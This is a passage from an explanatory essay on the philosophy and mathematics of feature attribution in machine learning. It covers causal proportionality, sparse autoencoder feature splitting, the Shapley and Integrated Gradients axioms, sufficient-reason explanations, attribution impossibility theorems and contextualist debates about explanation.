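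1. Sophie saw something scarlet, something red and something coloured. These descriptions differ only in how much they demand, and they compete to be the cause.
2. A cause must be required for its effect. If a less demanding event had happened without it, the effect would not have followed. Scarlet fails this test, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target.
3. A cause must be enough for its effect. If it had happened without some more demanding event, the effect would still have followed. Coloured fails this test, because Sophie would not have pecked at a blue target.
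4. Red passes both tests, so red is the cause.

Yablo concluded that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. The same reasoning has the awkward consequence that drinking hemlock did not cause Socrates' death, because any lethal poison would have killed him and so hemlock was not required. Many philosophers therefore treat proportionality as a virtue of causal claims but not as a condition for their truth.

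Touborg keeps the strict requirement but makes it relative to a domain of events, which the context supplies. If "drinking a lethal poison" is not in the domain, no less specific event competes with drinking hemlock as the cause, so the ordinary claim that the hemlock caused the death is true. But the correct level of detail then depends partly on context.

### Which variables can compete?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't select the right level of explanation unless something else first limits the choice of variables. The paper criticises Woodward's theory, in which explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if we intervened on its causes. Woodward's earlier version of proportionality required a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

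The variable "red or not red" matches "peck or not peck", but "scarlet or not scarlet" doesn't, because Sophie also pecks at some colours that aren't scarlet. But Franklin-Hall points out that a variable could have just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so this variable also matches her pecking perfectly, and the rule gives no reason to prefer red.

The natural repair is to require a variable that covers all the ways the effect could come about. Red is then a better choice than scarlet, because the scarlet–cyan variable leaves out crimson and green. But Sophie might also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. Under the repaired rule, we should therefore choose a variable that has one value if the target is red or any of these things happens, and another value otherwise. Such explanations cause what Franklin-Hall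 calls "a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they give so little information about what actually happened.

Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for stable relationships, which hold under many background conditions. The long list looks less stable than red because each item on it needs its own conditions, such as light for seeing the target. But adding those conditions to the list makes it perfectly stable. Franklin-Hall concludes that the theory needs a further limit on variables, which might come from metaphysics or human interests.

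Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the theory needs no addition. Its goal is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. The red explanation includes everything in the scarlet–cyan one, because changing the target to cyan makes it not red. It also covers all the other colours, so it is strictly more informative.

The long list is not strictly more informative than red. From the list, we can infer that Sophie would not have pecked if the target had not been red and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her. But we can't infer that changing the target's colour alone would have stopped her, since she might have pecked because of a tickle. Blanchard counts this against the list, because it suggests interventions that would have made no difference.

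The reply depends on distinguishing alternatives from independent factors. Scarlet and crimson are alternatives, since a target can't be both all over, so it makes sense to group them as "red". Tickling is independent of colour, since someone can tickle a pigeon whatever colour the target is. Blanchard describes a related reply from Woodward, that using separate variables for colour, tickling and food shows that each has its own route to the peck. A blindfold would block the colour route and leave the others open.

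I find this convincing for colours, and it has a sensible consequence for classifiers.

A feature such as "blue eyes or pointed ears" would be a poor one for the animal classifier, because an image can have both, and removing one leaves the other in place. But the argument doesn't help with the choice between a wing and its pixels, because these are a whole and its parts, not coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing, as red and scarlet are. Franklin-Hall sets such cases aside, noting that Woodward's theory always favours the explanation in terms of parts, because such an explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

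### Does the effect settle the level of detail?

Suppose we have decided that the effect is whether Sophie pecks. We can then group all possible colours by how she responds to them. This always gives two groups, red and not red, whatever anyone's interests are. If the effect were how hard she pecks, and she pecked harder at brighter reds, the same procedure would divide red into several groups. Proportionality is objective to this extent, since the effect determines which differences in the cause matter.

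However, it may not rule out finer descriptions. In *Proportionality*, Woodward now says that causal claims should avoid both asserting dependencies that don't exist and omitting ones that do. Avoiding omissions is a matter of degree. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Woodward accepts their point that it would be odd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 merely because X being 22 would have had the same effect.

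Hitchcock goes further in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*. A hook can hold 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture falls off it. We could say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. We could also give its exact weight and add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The second explanation leaves out nothing about how falling depends on weight, and the exact weight is also useful for working out the postage or whether someone can lift the picture. Woodward agrees, and says that proportionality requires a certain amount of detail but allows more.

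Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that people may also want less detail than proportionality recommends. Suppose that one brand of cigarette carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than others. A variable that distinguishes the brands then captures more of what the risk depends on. But someone who will avoid all cigarettes to avoid cancer has no use for the distinction. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest measuring the value of the extra information by how much a person would pay for it before choosing what to do. A person who would pay nothing loses nothing of value by using the coarser variable.

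Woodward finds this mostly plausible. He points out that some simplifications lose almost no information, such as replacing the positions and speeds of a gas's molecules with its temperature and pressure. When a simplification does lose information, he doubts there is a single correct way to weigh the loss against other goals.

This matters a lot for neural networks, because their logits change slightly with almost any change to the input. Two shades of red might give husky logits of 7.00 and 6.99. If we group only the shades that have exactly the same effect, we will hardly group any. If the effect is the label "husky" instead of the logit, thousands of shades may fall into one group. Someone explaining a logit in terms of anything as broad as "red" must therefore decide how much variation to ignore. The effect and the range of possible inputs determine how much information each grouping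 loses, but not how much variation to ignore.

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) applies Woodward's theory to AI and counts an explanation as deeper if it uses more abstract variables, covers more cases or is more accurate. He discusses a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, which a classifier labelled "banana". When the shovel was red or blue, the classifier labelled the picture correctly. Comparing yellow with blue, like comparing scarlet with cyan, shows that colour made a difference, but it doesn't show which shades of yellow have this effect or whether a yellow flower would have it too. A heat map that highlights the shovel gives even less information, because it doesn't indicate that colour mattered.

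### Pixels, regions and words

Anyone computing an attribution also has to choose which parts of the input to treat as units. In the original attribution for the husky logit, the muzzle scored 3 and the eyes and ears scored 2 each, so the muzzle ranked first. If we treat the eyes and ears as one feature, that feature scores 4 and the muzzle ranks second, even though the model and the original scores are the same.

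To compare attributions with different units, we need a grouping map, which assigns small units to larger ones and specifies how to combine their scores. Suppose a language model splits "unhelpful" into three tokens that score 0.2 each, while "slow" is a single token that scores 0.4. If we add the token scores, "unhelpful" gets 0.6 and is the more important word, but if we average them or take the highest, it gets 0.2 and "slow" is more important.

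Adding the scores of several features doesn't always give the score that the method would give them as a single feature, though adding seems natural when scores are meant to divide up a total. Suppose a fire needs a match, oxygen and dry leaves, and the reference has none of them. The Shapley value gives each a score of 1/3. If we treat the match and the leaves as one feature, that feature and oxygen each get 1/2, but adding the original scores for the match and the leaves gives 2/3.

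Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 in both cases, because grouping features doesn't change its path. Grouping does change the orders that the Shapley value averages over, so the two methods, which agree when every feature is separate, disagree when two are grouped. A benchmark that compares methods therefore has to fix the units as well as the reference.

Removing features one at a time can produce a larger gap. If we erase a single pixel from a bird's wing, the surrounding pixels still show a wing, so the output may hardly change. Every pixel in the wing could score close to zero, even though erasing the whole wing would change the label. Both results are correct, but no way of adding up the pixel scores gives the wing's score.

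### Features that a network learns

Researchers who study the inside of a language model can't rely on familiar units such as words or wings. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites this list x as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary:

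x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction, together with its activity, a latent. The SAE is trained to reproduce x accurately while using only a few latents at a time. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, and researchers use them as features when they trace circuits, the connected components behind a particular behaviour. Researchers choose the number of latents, m, before training.

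That number affects which features appear. A small SAE may have one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent splitting into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger SAE may have no general punctuation latent, even if the model responds to punctuation in general, just as in Sophie's case it would have latents for scarlet and crimson but none for red.

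The pressure to use few latents at once encourages features to split. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a blue square needs two at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although it contains no new information.

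*C2R* (2026) proves, for a case with two latents, that common sparsity rules favour splitting over the ideal features when both reproduce the activations equally well. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an accurate SAE must split a multidimensional feature if it can use fewer latents at once than the feature has dimensions. Splitting can therefore reflect the training rule as much as the model.

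### Is there a canonical dictionary?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE made a smaller one more accurate, the latent represented something the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the smaller one less accurate, the latent probably duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented.

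Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they mostly classified latents by the similarity of their directions. In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE therefore missed some features altogether and represented others more coarsely.

Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 latents to find out whether those latents could be divided further. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

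These parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they don't fully account for "Einstein". Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that the model uses the parts separately. The evidence against completeness is stronger, at least for small SAEs. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist, and recommend choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task.

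Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed dictionary of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active for any input. They prove that this dictionary is the only efficient one if the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough. A smaller dictionary that still described every input exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

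The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, but the theory predicts that as SAEs grow, they will keep the most common atomic features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

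The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting will return in large enough SAEs. Peng and colleagues found examples of this, including a feature for the prefix "a". The table shows how often three latents were active on inputs with four longer prefixes.

| SAE size and latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, "a" latent | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, "a" latent | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
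| 2,048, "ab" latent | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent no longer responded to most inputs that a more specific latent covered. In much larger SAEs, a latent again matched the broad prefix well. The dip in how well a latent matched the prefix disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused much of the splitting.

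These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, because a growing dictionary can keep most of its old features and still gain many new ones. Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a small SAE survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how many features of a larger SAE were already in a small one. The two groups disagree, however, about which features are basic. Leask and colleagues describe latents from a large SAE as combinations of simpler ones like those in small SAEs. Peng and colleagues instead break a small SAE's latent for "transform" into separate latents from a large SAE, including ones for the Transformers films and electrical transformers.

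Persistence across sizes is a good reason to take the surviving features seriously, but about 30% of the directions did not survive, and the tests covered only two models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them, so an SAE doesn't reveal the unique set of features. Peng and colleagues' main theorem assumes that such cases don't arise.

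Even a canonical dictionary would contain features at several levels of detail. The largest SAE for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features, with chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. When a text about hash browns activates all three, an attribution still has to divide the credit among them.

The mathematics leaves some freedom in how to do this. Peng and colleagues show that when a narrow feature is active only if a broad one is, one can move part of the narrow feature's direction into the broad feature's activity without changing the total or which inputs activate each feature. Suppose "food" contributes 2 to some output and "potatoes" contributes 3. If we redefine "potatoes" as whatever potatoes add beyond one further unit of "food", the contributions become 4 and 1. "Food" is now the more important feature, although the model, the text and the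 output are the same.

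## Attempts to select features without reference to context

We can move credit between "food" and "potatoes" without changing the model, which is a reason to look for principles that leave only one answer. Several theorems seem to provide them, because each shows that only one attribution method meets certain reasonable requirements.

### Axioms that leave one method

Lloyd Shapley proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1953. Applied to models, it starts from a value function v and sets four requirements, or axioms:

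- Completeness: the scores add up to the output with all the features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other value functions, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms. To see why, suppose the animal classifier's husky logit had an extra term, 4MB, which adds 4 when the muzzle and blue eyes are both present. Linearity lets us score this term separately. The term doesn't depend on pointed ears, so they get 0. Symmetry gives the muzzle and eyes equal scores, and completeness makes each score 2. Adding these to the original scores of (3, 2, 2) gives (5, 4, 2). We can break any value function into terms like this one, so the axioms determine every score.

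But someone has to choose the value function v first. In the example with two income columns, the interventional scores (1, 0) and the conditional scores (1/2, 1/2) are both Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms. Even the dummy axiom doesn't exclude the conditional scores, which give half the credit to a column the model doesn't use. The axiom requires a zero score for features that add nothing to v, but under the conditional value function, learning the second column's value changes the expected output.

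Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms to justify Integrated Gradients because they couldn't determine from experiments whether strange results came from the attribution method, the model or the altered test images. They argued that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the reference to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom while giving the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. They also argued that Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that treats symmetrical features alike.

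Other researchers found counterexamples to both steps. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that symmetry restricts the path only when two features share both a starting value and an ending value. A method can use straight paths in those cases, curved paths in all others, and still preserve symmetry. They admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

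Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). One of their four versions also requires scores to stay the same when we convert a feature and its reference value from, say, Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale any problem so that every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, and symmetry forces the path to be straight. Among methods that follow one path on which no feature moves backwards, only Integrated Gradients meets all the requirements.

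These theorems also take the main choices as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a function of an input, a reference and a model, where the model is a single output, such as the probability of one class. They show that the more widely accepted axioms allow any average over monotone paths from the reference to the input. The Shapley value is one of these averages, since each order of adding features is a path, and it can disagree with Integrated Gradients. They think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and regard the extra axioms as a guide to the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable.

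The reference can't simply be left out of the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Suppose a model outputs 5 for every input. Completeness without a baseline would require the scores to add up to 5, but no feature affects the output, so each score should be 0.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's results also show that, once we choose a baseline, completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom fix the scores of every model that adds up separate functions of each feature. For the husky logit and the blank image, (3, 2, 2) is therefore the only answer that satisfies these axioms. If a smooth model is nearly linear, all methods give nearly the same scores, provided they satisfy the axioms and their scores don't jump when the model changes slightly. These methods can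 disagree more when the model curves more sharply.

### Neutral starting points

If an attribution needs a reference, the next best thing would be one so neutral that nobody could object to it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. The scores then add up to roughly the model's output, so we can describe them as dividing the output among the features without mentioning the reference. Another advantage is that we can identify the neutral input from the model's own behaviour.

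Usually, however, many inputs meet this criterion. In the loan example, the average applicant and the barely approved applicant both scored 52, the pass mark. A model that gave probabilities could be equally uncertain about both, yet one comparison attributes the refusal to a short credit history and the other to a low income. With three features, the applicants who score 52 form a plane. We could choose the one closest to the refused applicant, but we would first have to decide how many dollars of debt count as the same distance as one year of credit history.

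Setting every feature to zero picks out a single input, but which one depends on the units. Suppose a model predicts that an ice-cream stall sells two more cones for each extra degree Celsius. On a 20°C day, the temperature scores 40 compared with 0°C. If the stall records temperatures in Fahrenheit, zero is about −18°C, and the same temperature scores about 76. The Fahrenheit axiom doesn't prevent this difference, because it applies only when we convert the reference along with the input.

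A blurred copy of an image, intended as a neutral reference, removes detail while keeping the overall picture. Blurring hardly changes a large area of one colour, so the pixels inside it get scores close to zero. If a classifier recognises bananas by their yellow colour, the attribution will miss the main reason for the label, because a blurred banana is still yellow.

Averaging over many references avoids relying on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which references to include. Giving every possible input equal weight seems to remove this choice too. Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a method that does this. For a model with two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other takes every value equally often. They describe this as assuming no prior over the inputs.

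But equal weighting depends on how we measure the features. Suppose a model values square plots of land by multiplying soil quality by area, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a plot with perfect soil, the score for quality is the average area. Weighting all areas equally gives an average of 1/2, but weighting all side lengths equally gives 1/3, because a plot with side s has area s², and the average of s² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The score changes even though the plots and the model's valuations stay the same.

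Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach this method by scoring very simple models and combining them into more complicated ones. The simplest models output 1 when every feature is within a certain range and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of them requires income to be in a range that covers a tenth of the scale and age to be in one that covers nine-tenths. If an applicant meets both conditions, income gets 0.9 and age gets 0.1, because the age condition is so easy to meet. This rule is sensible, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that other rules for the simple models produce other existing attribution methods, so people still have to choose how to score the simple models, instead of choosing axioms.

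### Gradients

A gradient needs no reference. It measures how quickly the output changes as each feature changes slightly, which is a definite fact about the model at a given input. Networks that compute the same function also have the same gradients.

The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes to a feature, but only that. One more dollar of income may make no difference to a rich applicant who would be refused with no income at all. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature does and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 without the feature. They count this as a failure because they require a non-zero score whenever changing one feature from its baseline value changes the output. However, that requirement depends on a baseline.

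Gradients also depend on units. With income in tens of thousands of dollars, debt in thousands and credit history in years, the gradient of the lender's formula is (10, −1, 4), so income ranks first. If we measure income and debt in dollars, the gradient becomes (0.001, −0.001, 4), and credit history ranks as 4,000 times as important as either. We could make the features comparable by multiplying each gradient by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, but then the result depends on a reference group again. The problem is much less serious for images, since pixels normally share one brightness scale.

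People can disagree about whether the gradient picks out the right features even for a linear model, where the gradient is the list of weights. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give non-zero scores to features with no statistical association with the model's target. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus traffic noise, and another records only the traffic. A model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The traffic recording alone contains no information about the voice, but the model cannot recover the voice without it. The traffic recording should therefore score 0 if the scores are meant to show which recordings are informative by themselves, and −1 if they are meant to show how the model uses them.

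### Features that guarantee the output

Some computer scientists want to replace scores with guarantees. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, complains that popular methods can produce explanations that fit contradictory predictions, such as an explanation of a refused loan that is equally consistent with an approved one. Logic-based methods look instead for a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. This is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set S is sufficient for the prediction at input x if

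M(z) = M(x) for every allowed input z that agrees with x on S

where M is the classifier. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee.

This is probably the most promising attempt to select features without reference to context. It needs no baseline, path, probabilities or units, and automated reasoning programs can check the guarantee.

In the animal classifier, "husky" has the highest logit outright for five of the eight possible images. It ties with both other classes for the blank image, with "shih-tzu" when only a muzzle is present, and with "cat" when only pointed ears are. If a tie counts as a failure to predict "husky", the image with all three features has two minimal sufficient reasons for that prediction, and they share no features. One is blue eyes, because the classifier predicts "husky" for all four images that contain them. The other is a muzzle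 and pointed ears, which guarantee the prediction together but not separately. The muzzle, which had the highest attribution score, appears only in the second.

The definition doesn't favour either reason. We could add a rule to choose the smallest reason, but several may be equally small. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) listed every minimal sufficient reason for predictions on six datasets. The average number per prediction ranged from 1.8 to 59.2 across datasets.

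They also studied the reverse question of which features would have to change to get a different prediction. A minimal set of these features is called a contrastive explanation. For the image with all three features, changing the muzzle and blue eyes is enough to stop the model from predicting "husky", and so is changing the blue eyes and pointed ears.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because if all the features in a sufficient reason stay fixed, the prediction can't change. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition. Likewise, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Computer scientists call this relationship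 hitting-set duality.

The duality holds only when the foil is "anything except this prediction". If the foil is one particular alternative, there may be no change that produces it. In the animal classifier, no combination of the three features gives "cat" a higher logit than every other class, but we can still attribute the difference between the husky and cat logits.

The sufficient reasons also depend on how we divide the classes. If the features only need to guarantee "dog", a tie between "husky" and "shih-tzu" no longer matters, and the muzzle alone is enough.

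| Prediction | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | {blue eyes}, {muzzle, pointed ears} | {muzzle, blue eyes}, {blue eyes, pointed ears} |
| Dog | {blue eyes}, {muzzle} | {muzzle, blue eyes} |

The pointed ears have disappeared from the second row, and "dog" has two reasons of exactly the same size.

The condition "whatever values the other features take" also depends on a choice of which values to allow. If the classifier only receives pictures of animals with muzzles, pointed ears alone guarantee "husky", and the muzzle is no longer part of that reason. Marques-Silva describes recent work on restricting the inputs in this way. The set of allowed inputs serves much the same purpose as a reference group, but it requires less information, because we need to know only which inputs are possible, not how common they are.

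For images, the usual choice is to let every pixel take any value, which allows many pictures no camera would produce. Ignatiev and colleagues examined a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", changing a single pixel near the edge could change the prediction. Generated digits often had a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect them. By duality, every sufficient reason for calling this "6" real must include each edge pixel that can change the prediction on its own. This is a useful discovery about the classifier, but it depends on allowing pictures in which only one edge pixel changes.

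A guarantee can also be too demanding, since a single exception among millions of inputs breaks it. Marques-Silva discusses probabilistic versions that give up some certainty in exchange for smaller sets of features. These require a probability distribution over the inputs and a decision about how much certainty is enough.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the same definitions to concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when they erase all the others from the model's internal representation of an image. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was enough. The answers are easier to understand than lists of pixels, but they depend on the list of concepts and the method of erasing them. Canizales and colleagues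 test three such methods.

### Giving the whole function

We can avoid selecting features by describing everything the model does. For the animal classifier, this takes a table with eight rows, one for each combination of muzzle, blue eyes and pointed ears, and three columns of logits. The table is the same whatever anyone wants to know. We can use it to work out every score and sufficient reason given so far for this classifier, except those that involve extra terms or classes.

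The same is true of the lender's formula. An applicant who knows the formula can compare themselves with the average applicant, a barely approved one or anyone else. But the formula doesn't determine which comparison to make, so it doesn't establish whether income or credit history was the main reason for the refusal. Similarly, the rangers and the visitors from Venus could both accept a full causal diagram of the forest fire and still pick different causes from it.

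A complete description also quickly becomes too long to read. With 20 yes-or-no features, a table listing the output for every input has more than a million rows. A network's weights are a more compact description, but almost nobody can use them to answer a question about a particular prediction. Charts that show how the output varies with one feature are much easier to read, but the person drawing them has to choose values for the other features.

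The whole function is context-free, but it doesn't select any features. Context matters only when someone makes a selection, because people who select different features from the same table of inputs and outputs can still agree about everything the model does.

### The impossibility theorems

People usually want to use an attribution to predict how the model would behave if something changed, not just to divide a difference in output accurately. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that many attributions can't be relied on for such predictions.

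Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone has two hypotheses about the model, for example that a small increase in income would raise the output or that it would lower it, and uses the scores to choose between them. Their theorems show that any rule for choosing can fail to do better than random guessing. The theorems apply to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

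Two models with a single feature illustrate the idea. In both, the reference is 0 and the actual input is 2.

- Model A rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 2, and keeps rising at the same rate.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the feature is 2.

Each model outputs 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But if the feature increases from 2 to 2.1, model A's output rises to 1.05 and model B's falls to 0.9. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the output will rise or fall.

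Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature using only its own function. We can therefore replace a function like A with one like B without changing any scores. Averaging over many references doesn't solve the problem, because we can also alter a model far from the actual input until the average is the same.

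The score of 1 still correctly measures how much the output changed between the reference and the input. The mistake is to use it to describe what happens near the input. This is a strong argument for claim (a), that an attribution is incomplete without its comparison.

The result doesn't apply if we know that the model is linear. A linear model can't bend as model B does, so a score of 1 over a distance of 2 means a slope of 1/2. The result also doesn't cover gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients succeed when the changes are small enough. The theorems concern what can happen across a whole class of models, so they don't imply that attributions are no better than guesses for a typical network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in neural networks trained on real data, which suggests that it isn't confined to invented functions.

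Other papers sometimes overstate the theorems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes them as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe them as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorems show that satisfying both doesn't make a method's scores a reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

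Caraker and colleagues prove another impossibility theorem, about retraining models. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, training twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second. No ranking can therefore be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

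Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP scores of many models, typically at least 25, and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it describes what a training procedure tends to produce rather than any one model. Caraker and colleagues object that if a refusal notice used one model's ranking, the reasons it gave could depend on a random seed. That is a good reason to worry about how the lender makes decisions, but the notice should still describe the model that refused the applicant.

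### Starting from a task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a concrete task. Without one, they say, the aim of understanding a model is "not well defined". Their examples include finding out how income affects a predicted probability of default and checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

Once someone has defined the task, they can often test the model directly. To find what income would get the refused applicant a loan, the lender can keep the debt and credit history fixed and raise the income in small steps until the model accepts the applicant, which happens at $62,000. To check whether a model relies on a watermark, a developer can add it to some images, remove it from others and see whether the labels change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

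The number of runs grows quickly when many features may change together. Trying every combination of ten values for three features takes 1,000 runs, and for ten features it takes 10 billion. The task has to limit the search, for example by specifying that the applicant can change their income but not the length of their credit history. In the loan case, the task also specifies most of what an attribution would otherwise leave unstated. The foil is acceptance, the inputs to compare are the applicant now and the same applicant with a higher income, and income is the only feature in question.

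## Whether a fully specified question has one correct answer

If a refused applicant asks how much extra income would have earned them the loan, with everything else unchanged, the lender's formula gives one answer, $22,000. Invariantists, among whom Wayne counts Woodward, believe that every explanatory question has one correct answer once someone has stated it in full. If they are right, features would have one correct ranking for each contrast, reference input and level of detail. Any other ranking would be either a mistake or an answer to a different question.

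Contextualists think that context can affect the answer as well as the question, but they disagree about how far its influence extends.

### The "anything goes" objection

In van Fraassen's theory, context also supplies the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason that counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987) that this allows "anything goes" in explanation. Their main example, as Lloyd and Anderson report in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the asker takes astral influence as the relevance relation, a true description of where the stars and planets were that day counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon argue that for any two true statements, there is some relevance relation under which the first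 explains the second.

If any relevance relation were allowed, every ranked list of features would be correct under some relation, so nobody could criticise any of them. For example, a lender could tell a refused applicant that the reason was their star sign.

Lloyd and Anderson reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then selects among the factors that are. No accepted science treats the stars as relevant to when people die, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy before considering any answers.

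They illustrate the reply with a study in which only one person in a group developed lung cancer. Bill asks Jane and Dick to explain this from the person's smoking history. Jane accepts a biomedical theory that links smoking to cancer, and answers that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If his only basis is a tarot reading, he can't reject the question and can at most say he doesn't know the answer. But he may reject it if he has good grounds for a scientific theory on which smoking doesn't matter.

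This clears van Fraassen of endorsing astrology, but it makes relevance depend on the theories that a community accepts. Kitcher and Salmon argue that to justify any such restriction, he would have to admit that good theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting what we can observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson respond that nobody has access to objective relevance except through current theories. Van Fraassen and his critics will therefore accept and reject the same explanations in practice, whatever they think makes those explanations correct.

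The dispute matters less for trained models, because anyone with access to a model can run it. If star sign isn't an input to the lender's formula, changing an applicant's star sign doesn't change the output, whatever theory anyone holds. But someone still has to choose what makes a feature relevant, as the two income columns showed. If a feature only has to carry information about the output, even star sign could be on the list, as long as applicants with one sign happened to have higher incomes.

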